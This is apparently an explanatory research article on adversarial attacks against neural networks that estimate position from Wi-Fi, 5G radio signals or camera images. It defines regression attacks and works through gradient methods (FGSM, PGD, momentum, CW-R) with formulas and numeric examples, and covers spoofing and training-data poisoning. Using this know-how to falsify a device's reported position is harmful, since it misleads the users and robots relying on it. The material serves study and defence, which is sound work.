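# Adversarial examples in regression and localisation networks and their effects on user trust

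## What is an adversarial example when the output is a position?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a trained neural network give a badly wrong output. Most research concerns classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. For example, an attacker alters a photograph of a dog by amounts too small to see, and the network labels it a ship. Regression networks, which output one or more continuous numbers such as a price, a steering angle or a pair of coordinates, have the same weakness.

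A localisation network estimates the position, and sometimes the orientation, of a device or camera from measurements such as Wi-Fi signal strengths, the finer detail of a mobile-phone signal, or a camera image. An attacker who perturbs that input can shift the reported position by metres, or in some settings by hundreds of metres, while the map on the user's screen still looks normal. The subject therefore covers both how far the position moves and whether the people relying on it notice.

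Researchers already knew of adversarial perturbations in older machine-learning methods when Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) took up regression in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*. That paper dates the discovery in deep networks to 2014 and describes regression as little explored. Working definitions of a regression attack existed by 2024, although Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) still wrote in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* that there was no formal one. These definitions differ in ways that matter when the output is a position in metres.

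### Three kinds of localisation network

Training usually starts from pairs: a measurement $x_i$ and the position $p_i$ at which someone took it. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven Wireless Positioning*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\;\ell\big(F(x_i;\theta),\,p_i\big)$$

where $F$ is the network, $\theta$ its adjustable weights and $\ell$ a loss, for instance the distance between the predicted and the true position. Training adjusts the weights until the average loss is small. The average runs over measured inputs only, so a network can do well on it and still jump by many metres for an input that lies close to $x_i$ but that nobody ever measured.

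The simplest radio input is a received signal strength indicator (RSSI) fingerprint, the list of signal strengths that a device receives from nearby access points. In an office corridor the list might begin −48, −63, −71, in decibels relative to one milliwatt. A surveyor walks the building and records fingerprints at known spots. Older systems compare a new fingerprint with the stored ones and average the positions of the closest matches. A network instead learns a mapping from the list to two coordinates, and Pan and colleagues point out that its running time no longer grows with the size of the survey. They suggest small, fully connected networks for such short inputs. Some fingerprint networks are classifiers that output a room or a grid cell instead of coordinates, so measuring their error in metres requires looking up the distance between cells.

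Channel state information (CSI) records how the path between transmitter and receiver altered a radio signal, in far more detail than RSSI, which gives one number per transmitter. CSI gives the strength and phase at many frequencies for every antenna or, after a standard transformation, the strength of the echoes that arrive at each delay. The result is a matrix similar to an image, so it suits convolutional networks, which scan for local patterns. The network can output the coordinates ("direct" positioning) or an intermediate quantity ("assisted" positioning), such as the signal's arrival time, its angle, or the probability that nothing blocks the straight path. In assisted positioning, a geometric calculation then uses that quantity to find the coordinates.

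*An O-RAN Framework for AI/ML-Based Localization with OpenAirInterface and FlexRIC* (Bouknana, Ahadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a CSI network run on a working 5G testbed at EURECOM, a French research school. Two radio units with four antennas each cover a terrace of about 50 by 10 metres. The network takes in a matrix of echo strengths and outputs two coordinates. Training needed no surveyed positions because the loss compared the network's output with differences in signal arrival time and with displacements from a separate motion sensor, a method known as channel charting. The positioning system also includes a moving-average filter that smooths the estimates and a display that plots them on a map, so an error in the network's output reaches the user only after passing through both.

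Camera localisation has several branches. Dang and Li (2026), in *MultiLoc*, survey them while presenting a network of their own:

- Absolute pose regression takes one image and outputs the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation, in the coordinates of a scene that the network learned from images with known poses.
- Relative pose regression takes the new image together with one or more reference images, and outputs the camera's motion between them. Adding that motion to the known pose of a reference image gives the position.
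- Scene coordinate regression outputs, for points in the image, the matching three-dimensional points in the scene. A separate geometric solver then finds the pose from which those points would land where the image shows them. Training fits the network to one scene at a time, again from images with known poses.
- Visual place recognition finds a position by matching the current image to stored images of known places. The network turns each image into a vector, and training pulls the vectors of one place together and pushes those of different places apart.

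MultiLoc combines these branches. It uses a place-recognition network to retrieve ten reference images, then feeds them, their poses and the new image into a relative pose regressor with 1.1 billion parameters. The regressor outputs three numbers for position, four for orientation and two for focal length. Its training loss sums the absolute errors in each group, with learned weights to balance metres against rotation. An attacker can target either network. Attacking the regressor shifts the pose gradually, whereas attacking the retrieval network can bring back images of the wrong building, and the error can then be as large as the stored map.

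### Where the model runs, and who has standardised it

A positioning model can run on the device or off it. On-device positioning keeps the measurements and the calculation in the phone. In off-device positioning, a server computes the position from measurements made by the phone or by base stations receiving its transmissions. 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network specifications, distinguishes five arrangements, which Pan and colleagues describe in detail. *Introduction of AIML Positioning*, a 3GPP change request of September 2025, brought three of them into Release 19, the set of 5G specifications 3GPP was then completing.

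| Case | Where the model runs | Signals measured | Model output | In the Release 19 change request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phone | From base stations, by the phone | Position, or an intermediate quantity | Yes |
| 2a | Phone | From base stations, by the phone | Intermediate quantity, sent to the location server | No |
| 2b | Location server | From base stations, by the phone | Position | No |
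| 3a | Base station | From the phone, by the base station | Intermediate quantity, sent to the location server | Yes |
| 3b | Location server | From the phone, by the base station | Position | Yes |

In Release 18, 3GPP had only studied learned positioning. In Release 19 it began writing specifications for both the direct and assisted forms, according to *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) describes the matching changes in the core network. The location server computes the position with a model that it trained itself or obtained from the network's analytics function, and it can retrain the model or switch to another positioning method if results are poor. 3GPP's general description of the 5G radio network, *38.300 v19.3.0*, now refers to the amended specification for learned positioning, which suggests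 that the change request was approved. 3GPP's *Summary #2* (2025) records talks in November 2025 on maintenance, when delegates tidy the details of a feature they have already specified. ETSI published the Release 19 edition of the protocol between phones and the location server, *LTE Positioning Protocol (LPP)* (2026), in April 2026. Release 19 added the support for learned positioning that Bouknana and colleagues (2025) had reported missing from the 3GPP architecture.

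A specification that permits a feature does not show that an operator has switched it on. Research interest is clear, however. More than half of the wireless-positioning papers since 2023 use machine learning, according to a Google Scholar count by Pan and colleagues.

The 5G standard defines service levels whose permitted horizontal error ranges from 10 metres down to 0.3 metres, the tightest being for uses such as factory robots that must not collide. An attack that adds two metres of error might go unnoticed at the 10-metre level but would be ruinous at the 0.3-metre level. The change request also extends positioning integrity, the procedure a system uses to bound its own position error, to the new phone-based method. But 3GPP lets equipment makers decide how to determine errors and threats in the phone's and the base stations' own measurements.

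### From a wrong label to a wrong position

For a classifier the definition is short. Let $f(x)$ be the list of scores that the network gives to each label for input $x$; the label with the highest score wins. A perturbation $\delta$ makes an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max f(x+\delta)\neq\arg\max f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon.$$

An attack on a classifier succeeds when a small perturbation changes the label. Even a large change in the scores doesn't count if it fails to cross the boundary between two labels.

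Regression has no such boundary. Every perturbation that matters at all moves the output somewhat, and so does every draught of ordinary noise. Balda and colleagues express this by saying that regression has no natural margin, and their answer is to let the attacker push as far as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\|y-f(x+\delta)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the true answer, $f$ now outputs coordinates, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Yu and colleagues adopt the same idea and define the adversarial example as the input within the budget that has the greatest loss. Under this definition, every input has an adversarial example, and the interesting quantity is how large its loss is.

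The alternative is to fix a distance in advance. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, studied networks that output a steering angle from a road image. They count an altered image $\phi(x)$ as adversarial if

$$\|N(\phi(x))-N(x)\|\ge\theta,$$

where $N$ is the network and $\theta$ a deviation that the experimenter chooses. This restores a yes-or-no verdict and allows a success rate, but the rate means nothing without $\theta$. An attack that succeeds nine times in ten at one metre may succeed never at twenty.

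Suppose a phone lies at (12.0, 5.0), in metres from the corner of a building. From the genuine fingerprint, the network places it at (12.6, 5.8), an error of 1 metre. The attacker may change each signal strength by at most 2 decibels, and the worst fingerprint within that limit yields (18.0, 13.0). This output is 10 metres from the true position but 9 metres from the clean output, which was already off by 1 metre in the same direction. With $\theta$ = 5 metres, the attack succeeds by either measure. With $\theta$ = 9.5 metres, it succeeds only when measured from the true position, so it fails under the formula with $\theta$, which measures from the clean output.

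For an accurate network, the difference between maximum error and maximum deviation is small, and attackers often cannot choose between them. Balda and colleagues note that the attacker generally does not know the true answer but can use the network's clean output in its place, which makes the two measures the same. Attackers mostly find the worst $\delta$ by following the network's gradients rather than trying every possibility.

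Both definitions so far describe an untargeted attack, in which any wrong position will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a false position $t$ and looks for the perturbation that minimises $\|f(x+\delta)-t\|$ within the same budget. For example, the attacker might try to make a delivery robot report that it is at the loading bay when it is somewhere else. Targeted attacks are generally harder because the perturbation has to control the direction of the error as well as its size.

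### Does the true position stay the same?

All of this assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the right answer. Balda and colleagues make the assumption explicit for classifiers by imagining an "oracle" that always gives the correct label, in practice the human eye, and requiring that its label stay the same. Since nobody can write the oracle down as a formula, they replace it with the budget, presuming that a small enough change won't alter the correct label. Machiraju and Balasubramanian loosen the requirement by letting the altered image look different as long as a person would give the same answer for the task, a condition they call task-perceptual similarity. Adding fog to a road image meets this condition because a driver would still turn the wheel by the same angle.

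Whether a change meets the condition depends on the task. Rotation is on their list of changes that leave human judgement intact, which is true when the task is to name the object in a picture. It is false for camera pose regression, because a tilted camera would record the same rotated picture, and a network that reports a tilt has made no mistake.

Adversarial examples are harder to define for radio, because no person can look at forty signal strengths and say where the phone is. In open space, the received power falls by $20\log_{10}(d_2/d_1)$ decibels as the distance grows from $d_1$ to $d_2$, so moving a phone from 10 to 12.6 metres from an access point lowers the power by 2 decibels. An attacker who can change the signal by up to 2 decibels can produce the same drop while the phone stays still. If the network's output then moves by 2.6 metres, the network is responding as it was trained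 to, since a network that ignored such changes could not track a moving phone.

"True position" can mean either where the device physically is or the position that the signal best supports. Perturbing only the signal leaves the first unchanged but can shift the second. In the extreme case, the attacker exactly reproduces the fingerprint of a spot fifty metres away. The reported position is then wrong by fifty metres, but no network that works from that fingerprint alone could do better, because the same input has two correct answers. The error is therefore not a defect of the network, although the harm to the user is the same.

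The shift in the output should be compared with how far the device would really have to move to change the signal by the same amount. In the building example, the error grew by 9 metres after a change of 2 decibels per access point. If walking two or three metres could change the signal that much, the remaining six or seven metres come from the network. Experiments that report only the final error do not separate these two parts, and the signal change may account for more of the error as the perturbation budget grows.

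### Budgets, attackers and error measures

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. Suppose an attacker changes ten signal strengths by 2 decibels each. The $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest single change, is 2. The $\ell_2$ norm, the straight-line length, is $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3. The $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the changes, is 20, and the so-called $\ell_0$ norm, a count of the entries changed, is 10. If a second attacker changes the signal strength of one access point by 6 decibels, the first three norms are all 6 and the $\ell_0$ norm is 1. The two attacks are nearly equal in the $\ell_2$ norm, but the second is three times as large in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. They are also very different to carry out, since the second attacker needs to interfere with only one transmitter.

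The value of $\varepsilon$ can also be misleading because researchers usually rescale inputs before training. If signal strengths are rescaled from the range −100 to 0 down to 0 to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 equals 2 decibels. For images, a common $\varepsilon$ is 1/255, or one brightness step per pixel. Yu and colleagues used that value to attack networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph. Their own network's typical error rose from roughly 8.7 years on clean images to 10.8 years on attacked ones, so even a barely measurable change made it somewhat less accurate.

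Their attack was white-box, meaning the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but can send inputs and observe the outputs, or build a substitute network, attack that, and hope the perturbation also works on the target. Balda and colleagues cite evidence that perturbations often do transfer between networks. There are also intermediate cases, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Where the model runs affects which case is realistic. Anyone who buys a phone and has the skill can extract a model that runs on it, while a model on an operator's server is harder to copy. White-box results are best read as a worst case, while black-box results depend on the particular attacker's effort and luck.

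Error measures can hide an attack or exaggerate it. If ten position estimates are each wrong by 1 metre and an attack raises two of those errors to 46 metres, the mean error rises from 1 metre to 10. The median, the middle value when the errors are sorted by size, stays at 1 metre. The root-mean-square error, which Yu and colleagues report, weights large errors heavily and rises to nearly 21 metres. Camera papers such as Dang and Li's usually give medians, in metres for position and degrees for rotation, and a median does not reveal an attack that ruins fewer than half of the estimates. According to Gao and colleagues, the main measure in 3GPP's evaluations is the 90th percentile of horizontal error, the value that nine in ten estimates do not exceed. In the example it would be 46 metres, but it would have stayed at 1 metre if the attack had spoiled only one estimate.

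### Noise, spoofing and poisoned data

Ordinary noise can be as large as an adversarial perturbation but do far less damage. Signal strengths vary by a few decibels when someone walks past, and camera sensors add grain to every picture. These disturbances aren't chosen to mislead the network, so they rarely line up with the few directions in which the output is most sensitive. Balda and colleagues stress that a network may resist random noise well but adversarial perturbations badly, so testing it with random noise doesn't show how well it would withstand an attack.

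Natural fog is a hard input rather than an adversarial example, although weather can look like a borderline case. Machiraju and Balasubramanian describe fog as a natural adversary, and their foggy images changed the steering angle by nearly one radian (about 60 degrees) on average. Those images are adversarial because the researchers trained a generator to add fog in whatever way made the steering network err.

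Spoofing means transmitting false positioning signals, such as imitation satellite signals, so that a receiver computes a false position. It doesn't require a neural network, because the receiver calculates correctly from false data, and the false signals need not match the true ones within any set limit. An attack can be both spoofing and an adversarial example. Someone who transmits signals to slightly alter a phone's Wi-Fi fingerprint is spoofing, and is also making an adversarial example if they have tuned the alteration to the network that will process it. The distinction matters most for the evidence on people, which comes largely from falsified satellite positions rather than attacked networks.

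In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds false records to the training data, such as fingerprints with the wrong coordinates in a survey that volunteers contribute to. The trained network is then wrong even on unaltered inputs, or on inputs the attacker chose. An adversarial example changes only the network's input. Adversarial training also alters the training data, but the network's owner does it, adding perturbed inputs with their correct positions so that the network errs less under attack.

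## How can a small input change move the output so far?

A network combines many inputs, and an attacker who changes all of them at once can make every change push the output in the same direction. Each change may move the output only a few centimetres, but hundreds of them add up. A linear approximation of the network is enough to show this, and it also gives a formula for the largest shift and explains what the standard attacks search for.

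### The largest shift in a linearised network

Close to an input $x$, a small perturbation $\delta$ moves the output roughly in proportion:

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J\delta.$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of slopes with one row per output and one column per input. Each entry is the number of metres one output moves per unit change in one input. A network that takes 520 signal strengths and outputs two coordinates has a Jacobian with 1,040 entries. The attacker wants to make $J\delta$ as long as possible within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Balda and colleagues derive the solution for several kinds of budget.

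When the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation is limited to $\varepsilon$, the allowed perturbations form a ball, and the Jacobian $J$ maps that ball to an ellipse of reachable positions around the clean prediction. The farthest points on the ellipse are $\varepsilon\,\sigma_{\max}(J)$ from the clean prediction, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $J$. The attacker reaches them with a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ along the matching singular vector. Under an $\ell_1$ limit, the attacker moves the prediction farthest by applying the full perturbation to the single input whose column in $J$ is longest.

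The per-input ($\ell_\infty$) budget, which lets every input move by up to $\varepsilon$, is the usual one in this field. Pick a direction for the output, such as due east, and call it the unit vector $u$. The shift in that direction is

$$u^{\top}J\delta=\sum_i (J^{\top}u)_i\,\delta_i.$$

Each term in the sum is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $(J^{\top}u)_i$. The largest shift towards $u$ is therefore $\varepsilon\,\|J^{\top}u\|_1$, the limit on each input change times the sum of the absolute slopes.

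Finding the best direction as well is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The difficulty comes from networks with many outputs, such as those that produce whole images. When the output is only two coordinates, an attacker can try each compass direction and keep the best.

### A worked example with 520 inputs

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A linear model estimates one coordinate, the distance east, from 520 signal inputs. Each input has a weight of plus or minus 10 metres per unit, and the attacker may change each one by 0.02. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the shift is

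$$520\times 10\times 0.02=104\text{ metres}.$$

If the signs are random, the typical (root-mean-square) shift is

$$\sqrt{520}\times 10\times 0.02\approx 4.6\text{ metres}.$$

Random noise and an attack of the same size both make each of the 520 inputs contribute 0.2 metres, east or west. The noise has random signs, so most of its contributions cancel. Because they are independent, their variances add up to 520 × 0.2², or 20.8 square metres, which gives their total a standard deviation of 4.6 metres. The attack's contributions all point the same way, so their total grows with the number of inputs, while the noise total typically grows with the square root of that number. The attack therefore moves the output 520/√520 = √520, or about 23, times as far as the noise typically does.

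The example matches a real data format. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Floor Classification and Indoor Localization*, Patil, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked networks trained on a public Wi-Fi survey with 520 access points. When signal strengths are rescaled to between 0 and 1, a change of 0.02 is again about 2 decibels.

But the example also favours the attacker. The factor of √520 is the largest possible for 520 inputs and arises only because all the weights are equally large. If only one input had a non-zero weight, aligned and random changes would move the output equally far. The survey also covers three buildings, so a phone in one of them will not detect most of the access points. An attacker who could alter only 20 detectable ones could move the output 4 metres in this model, compared with 0.9 metres for random changes.

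Experiments show the same gap between noise and attack. In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) attacked models that estimate drowsiness or reaction time from electrical recordings of the brain. For a neural network predicting reaction time, perturbations with an average $\ell_2$ length of 3.7 raised the mean output from 0.53 to 0.73. Random noise of length 8.1 left the mean unchanged and did not shift the output for any recording by the 0.2 required for a successful attack. The recordings had 64 channels sampled 256 times a second, or over 16,000 numbers per second, so a square-root factor above 100 is plausible.

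### Three gradient attacks

Attackers rarely need to write out the Jacobian. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, can also give the gradient of a loss with respect to the input. For the squared-error loss $L(x)=\|f(x)-y\|_2^2$, where $y$ is the true position, this gradient is

$$\nabla L(x)=2J^{\top}\big(f(x)-y\big).$$

The term in brackets is the network's existing error, so following the gradient pushes the prediction further in the direction it is already wrong.

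The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. The attacker computes the gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input by the full budget:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L(x)\big).$$

*On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) shows that the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the best possible attack on a linear regression model under a per-input budget. In the 520-input example, it would produce the 104-metre shift. When a network predicts two coordinates, however, FGSM pushes the prediction in the direction of its existing error, which may not be the direction in which the output is most sensitive. If the clean prediction is slightly too far north, but the same budget could move it much further to the east than to the north, FGSM pushes it north and misses most of the available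 shift.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{k+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L(x_k)\big)\Big),\qquad x_0=x.$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and clipping returns any input that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original to the edge of the budget. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018) tests regression networks using ten steps of 0.025 within a budget of 0.1. Four steps are enough to reach the edge, so the other six let the attack change direction.

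The momentum iterative method (MIM) also takes small steps, but it follows a running total of gradients instead of the latest one:

$$g_{k+1}=\mu g_k+\frac{\nabla L(x_k)}{\|\nabla L(x_k)\|_2},\qquad x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{k+1}).$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. With $\mu=0$ the method uses only the current gradient, and with $\mu$ near 1 a single unusual gradient can hardly reverse the update's direction.

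Patil and colleagues applied all three attacks to Wi-Fi positioning. Their PGD formula, as written, scales the gradient to an $\ell_2$ length of 1 instead of taking its signs, so the same $\varepsilon$ allows a much smaller perturbation than in FGSM. Comparing attacks at equal $\varepsilon$ makes sense only if they use the same norm. With 520 inputs, an FGSM perturbation of 0.02 per input has an $\ell_2$ length of 0.46. PGD steps of that form, with the suggested step size of $\varepsilon$ divided by the number of steps, never exceed a total length of 0.02. In the worked example, this lower limit would reduce the largest shift from 104 metres to 4.6.

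### Why an attack can fail to start

When the clean prediction $f(x)$ stands in for an unknown true position, the loss becomes $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2$, with gradient

$$2J(x+\delta)^{\top}\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big).$$

At $\delta=0$ the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero too. The distance from the clean prediction is at its minimum there, and the gradient can't be used to find a direction that increases it. FGSM therefore returns the original input, PGD started from the clean input stays there however many steps it takes, and MIM divides zero by zero when it scales the gradient.

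The gradient of the squared output change is zero when the perturbation is zero, so Balda and colleagues start from a small random perturbation $\tilde\delta$. The gradient there is about $2J^{\top}J\tilde\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to its input, and it is almost never zero. Multiplying by $J^{\top}J$ stretches $\tilde\delta$ most along the direction in which the output changes fastest, so repeated small steps under an $\ell_2$ budget turn towards the top singular vector of $J$, which is the best perturbation in the linear derivation.

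A targeted attack also avoids the problem. With a false position $t$ as the target, the bracket starts as $f(x)-t$, whose length is the distance the attacker wants to move the output. The bracket is also nearly always nonzero at the start of an attack that uses the true position, because a real network nearly always has some error on clean inputs. Patil and colleagues can start PGD at the clean input without a random step because their loss contains the true position.

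### Asking for a shift of a chosen size

The attacks so far fix the budget and look for the largest shift. CW-R, Meng and colleagues' adaptation of a classifier attack by Carlini and Wagner, fixes the shift and looks for the smallest perturbation. For a model $g$ with a single output and a required increase $s$, it minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2+c\cdot\max\{\,g(x)+s-g(x'),\;0\,\}.$$

The second term measures how far the output still falls short of $g(x)+s$. Once the output gets there, this term is zero, and the first term pulls the perturbed input $x'$ back towards the original. The attacker writes $x'$ as $\tfrac12(\tanh\omega+1)$ and searches over $\omega$, which keeps every input between 0 and 1. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the output never reaches the required shift. CW-R chooses $c$ by binary search, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure,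 and returns the smallest successful perturbation. The gradient does not vanish at the clean input, because the output there is short by the full amount $s$.

For a linear model, the smallest perturbation that shifts the output by $s$ has length $s/\|\nabla g\|_2$. In the 520-input example, a 50-metre shift needs a change of just under 0.01 per input, or about 1 decibel. To aim at a false position $t$ instead, an attacker could replace the second term with $\max\{\|f(x')-t\|_2-r,\,0\}$, where $r$ is the distance from $t$ that the attacker will accept.

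Meng and colleagues compared CW-R with an iterative sign attack that used the same shortfall term. Both succeeded on about 99% or more of the recordings. CW-R took much more computation but needed smaller perturbations. On the reaction-time network, their length was 3.7, against 7.8 for the sign attack. CW-R also produced almost exactly the required shift of 0.2, while the sign attack overshot. By contrast, the loss that Machiraju and Balasubramanian use is the required deviation minus the actual one, so it keeps falling as the deviation grows, even after the attack has succeeded.

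### Where the straight-line picture breaks down

The Jacobian describes the network at one input only. Most networks contain units that switch on and off, and each switch changes the slopes.

Suppose again that each of the 520 inputs contributes 10 metres per unit, but that its slope reverses once the input has moved 0.01 in the direction that raises the output. If the clean prediction is slightly too high, FGSM moves every input by the full 0.02 in that direction, so the output rises by 52 metres and then falls back to where it began. PGD with steps of 0.005 does better because it stays near the reversal point and keeps the 52-metre rise. Moving the inputs the other way would have lowered the output by 104 metres, but PGD doesn't do this because the first gradient points up. From a random start anywhere within the budget, PGD would typically lower the output by about 78 metres, since a quarter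 of the inputs begin beyond their reversal point and move the wrong way.

The gap between a one-step attack (FGSM) and a many-step attack (PGD) is a rough test of how close to linear a network is. Nguyen and Raff ran both on six regression tasks, using networks with one hidden layer. On five tasks, the squared error under PGD was at most slightly over 1% higher than under FGSM, so the linear approximation held well. On the sixth, where the network scores how risky a program is, the gap was 16%. That network was also the only one whose output passed through a function that flattens towards 0 and 1, which may explain the larger gap.

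Deeper networks are more nonlinear, so repeating the linearisation can move their output further than a single step does. When Balda and colleagues attacked a network that adds colour to grey photographs, repeated linearisation lowered output quality by over 10 decibels compared with a single step, which means more than ten times the squared error. Camera networks are also deep, so one-step results probably understate how far their output can be pushed. In visual place recognition, the estimated position jumps when a different stored image becomes the best match, and a Jacobian cannot describe that jump.

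Projected gradient descent (PGD) may miss the worst case even after many steps. Haldar and Song treat it as a continuous flow and show that it can halt at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a maximum. The error an attack finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case error, and a failed attack is little evidence that the network is robust. An upper bound requires a certificate of the kind used in defences.

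### Why are trained networks so sensitive?

The formulas give the shift once the Jacobian is known, but they don't explain why training produces such large slopes. No explanation was yet widely accepted when Gorton and Lewis (2025) reviewed the proposals in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Most of the proposals concern classifiers, and the main ones are compatible with one another.

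The explanation behind the 520-input example is high input dimension. It comes from a 2014 hypothesis that classifiers are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. Balda and colleagues note that later work challenged this hypothesis. If this explanation is right, noise should move the output little, one-step attacks should work nearly as well as longer ones, and the shift should grow as inputs are added. The evidence on noise and on shallow networks fits these predictions.

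The prediction about growth is less certain, because the weights do not stay at 10 when a designer adds inputs. They have to shrink to keep the output in its normal range. If the inputs vary independently, the weights shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, and the largest shift still grows with that square root. If the inputs rise and fall together, the weights shrink in proportion to the number of inputs, and the largest shift does not grow. Wi-Fi signals lie between these cases, since signals from access points in the same corridor weaken together as a phone moves away.

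Nguyen and Raff's results also suggest that the number of inputs alone is a poor guide to how far the error will rise. With the same per-input budget, PGD raised the squared error of an undefended network by 9% on a crime dataset with 101 inputs and more than fivefold on medical scans with 384. On two ship-engine tasks with only 16 inputs, it rose about 50-fold and 95-fold, partly because the clean errors on those tasks were tiny.

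Nguyen and Raff themselves favour numerical instability. A function is locally Lipschitz with constant $K$ if, near $x$,

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le K\|\delta\|,$$

so a large $K$ leaves room for a large shift. This explanation predicts that reducing $K$ will reduce the damage. Their own penalty on unstable outputs lowered the attacked error on all six tasks, and the chapter on defences takes up that result. They also tested two rival ideas. Points with larger true values were not consistently easier to attack, nor were points in sparse regions of the data, and on the ship-engine tasks the most successful attacks came only in dense regions. For classifiers, *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) found that adversarial training shrinks the average Jacobian on perturbed inputs even though it does not penalise the Jacobian directly.

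This evidence is good, but the explanation nearly restates the problem. The smallest valid $K$ is by definition the steepest rate of change near $x$, so saying that a network is vulnerable because $K$ is large doesn't explain why training made $K$ large. Recent theory offers one reason.

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, asked how well any method could do against an attacker who moves each new input by up to $r$. Suppose there are $n$ training examples and $d$ inputs, and the true function has smoothness $\beta$. Up to constants, the smallest achievable worst-case squared error is

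$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The first term is the error caused by the attack. No method can avoid it, because the true function varies over a distance $r$ and the method cannot determine which nearby input was the original. The second term is the usual error from limited data. Below a critical attack size, this second term dominates and the attack adds almost no error.

Peng and Yang (2026) prove in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that a network that reproduces its training data exactly does worse than this limit. If one point's coordinates in a Wi-Fi survey are entered 8 metres off, a network that fits the survey exactly outputs that mistake whenever it receives that point's fingerprint. An attacker who can nudge a nearby fingerprint onto it can cause the same 8-metre error. Few ordinary inputs trigger such mistakes, but an attacker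 looks for them. More survey data can increase the error under attack, because more mistakes come within the attacker's reach. In one simulation with a fixed attack size, growing the training set from 80 to 300 points nearly doubled this error for an exact-fitting method, from 1.23 to 2.25, while the error for a smoother method fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

Peng and Yang saw the same pattern in a neural network that predicts a car's fuel economy from its weight and horsepower. As training went from 30 to 1,000 passes through the data, the error on clean inputs rose by 14%, while the error under attack more than doubled. With seven inputs instead of two, the attack increased the error less. Their theory predicts this, because data points lie further apart in a larger space and fewer spikes are within reach. The simple dimension argument implies the opposite. However, the extra inputs also made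 the network more accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to positioning. The theory assumes that inputs fill the whole space of possible values, but real fingerprints from one floor stay near a thin surface within the 520-dimensional space, because the phone can only move in two dimensions. An attacker can move the readings off that surface, and the theory explains little about what the network does there.

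A third explanation, proposed for classifiers by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that networks rely on features that are predictive but fragile. In positioning, an example might be a faint access point that a phone detects only at one end of a corridor. A difference of a few decibels then distinguishes places 40 metres apart, so training makes the output very sensitive to that signal, and an attacker who changes it by the same amount moves the output 40 metres. This sensitivity is not a training error, since ignoring the signal would reduce accuracy on clean data. If the explanation is right, networks trained to resist attack will drop such features.

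Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested that prediction on a small model, trained with a squared-error loss, that compresses 100 numbers into 20 and then rebuilds them. Thirty of the inputs were strong and 70 were weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones in every setting, including two in which ordinary training kept all 100. The design nearly guarantees this result. The stated settings give an attack budget of about 1 (in $\ell_2$ length), while a weak input never exceeded 0.2, so the attacker could overwrite any weak input completely.

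Elimadi's title refers to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and changing one feature disturbs others. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue more cautiously that it is sufficient but not necessary. In their small classifiers, the perturbations found by PGD closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. However, a close match is expected because those classifiers were linear up to their final scores, which makes the prediction equivalent to the Jacobian calculation. Nobody appears to have tested the idea on a localisation network.

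### Why attacks carry over to other networks

The success of a black-box attack through a substitute network depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. In the linear example, the shift that a perturbation built for one model causes in another depends on how often their weights have the same sign. If the signs match for 75% of the inputs, the second model's output moves half as far as the first's, or 52 metres. Even a fairly poor substitute can be useful, since 60% agreement still gives a shift of 21 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for random changes.

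Networks trained on similar data tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks because they learn similar slopes, as both the fragile-feature and superposition explanations predict. In Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic classifiers, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the models' internal arrangements of features became more alike. For regression, Meng and colleagues tested a neural network and ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, on perturbations made for the other model. The transferred attacks were less effective but still changed the outputs dramatically. The two models are very different, so their shared weaknesses suggest that much of the vulnerability comes from the data and the task. Changing the architecture is therefore unlikely to remove it.

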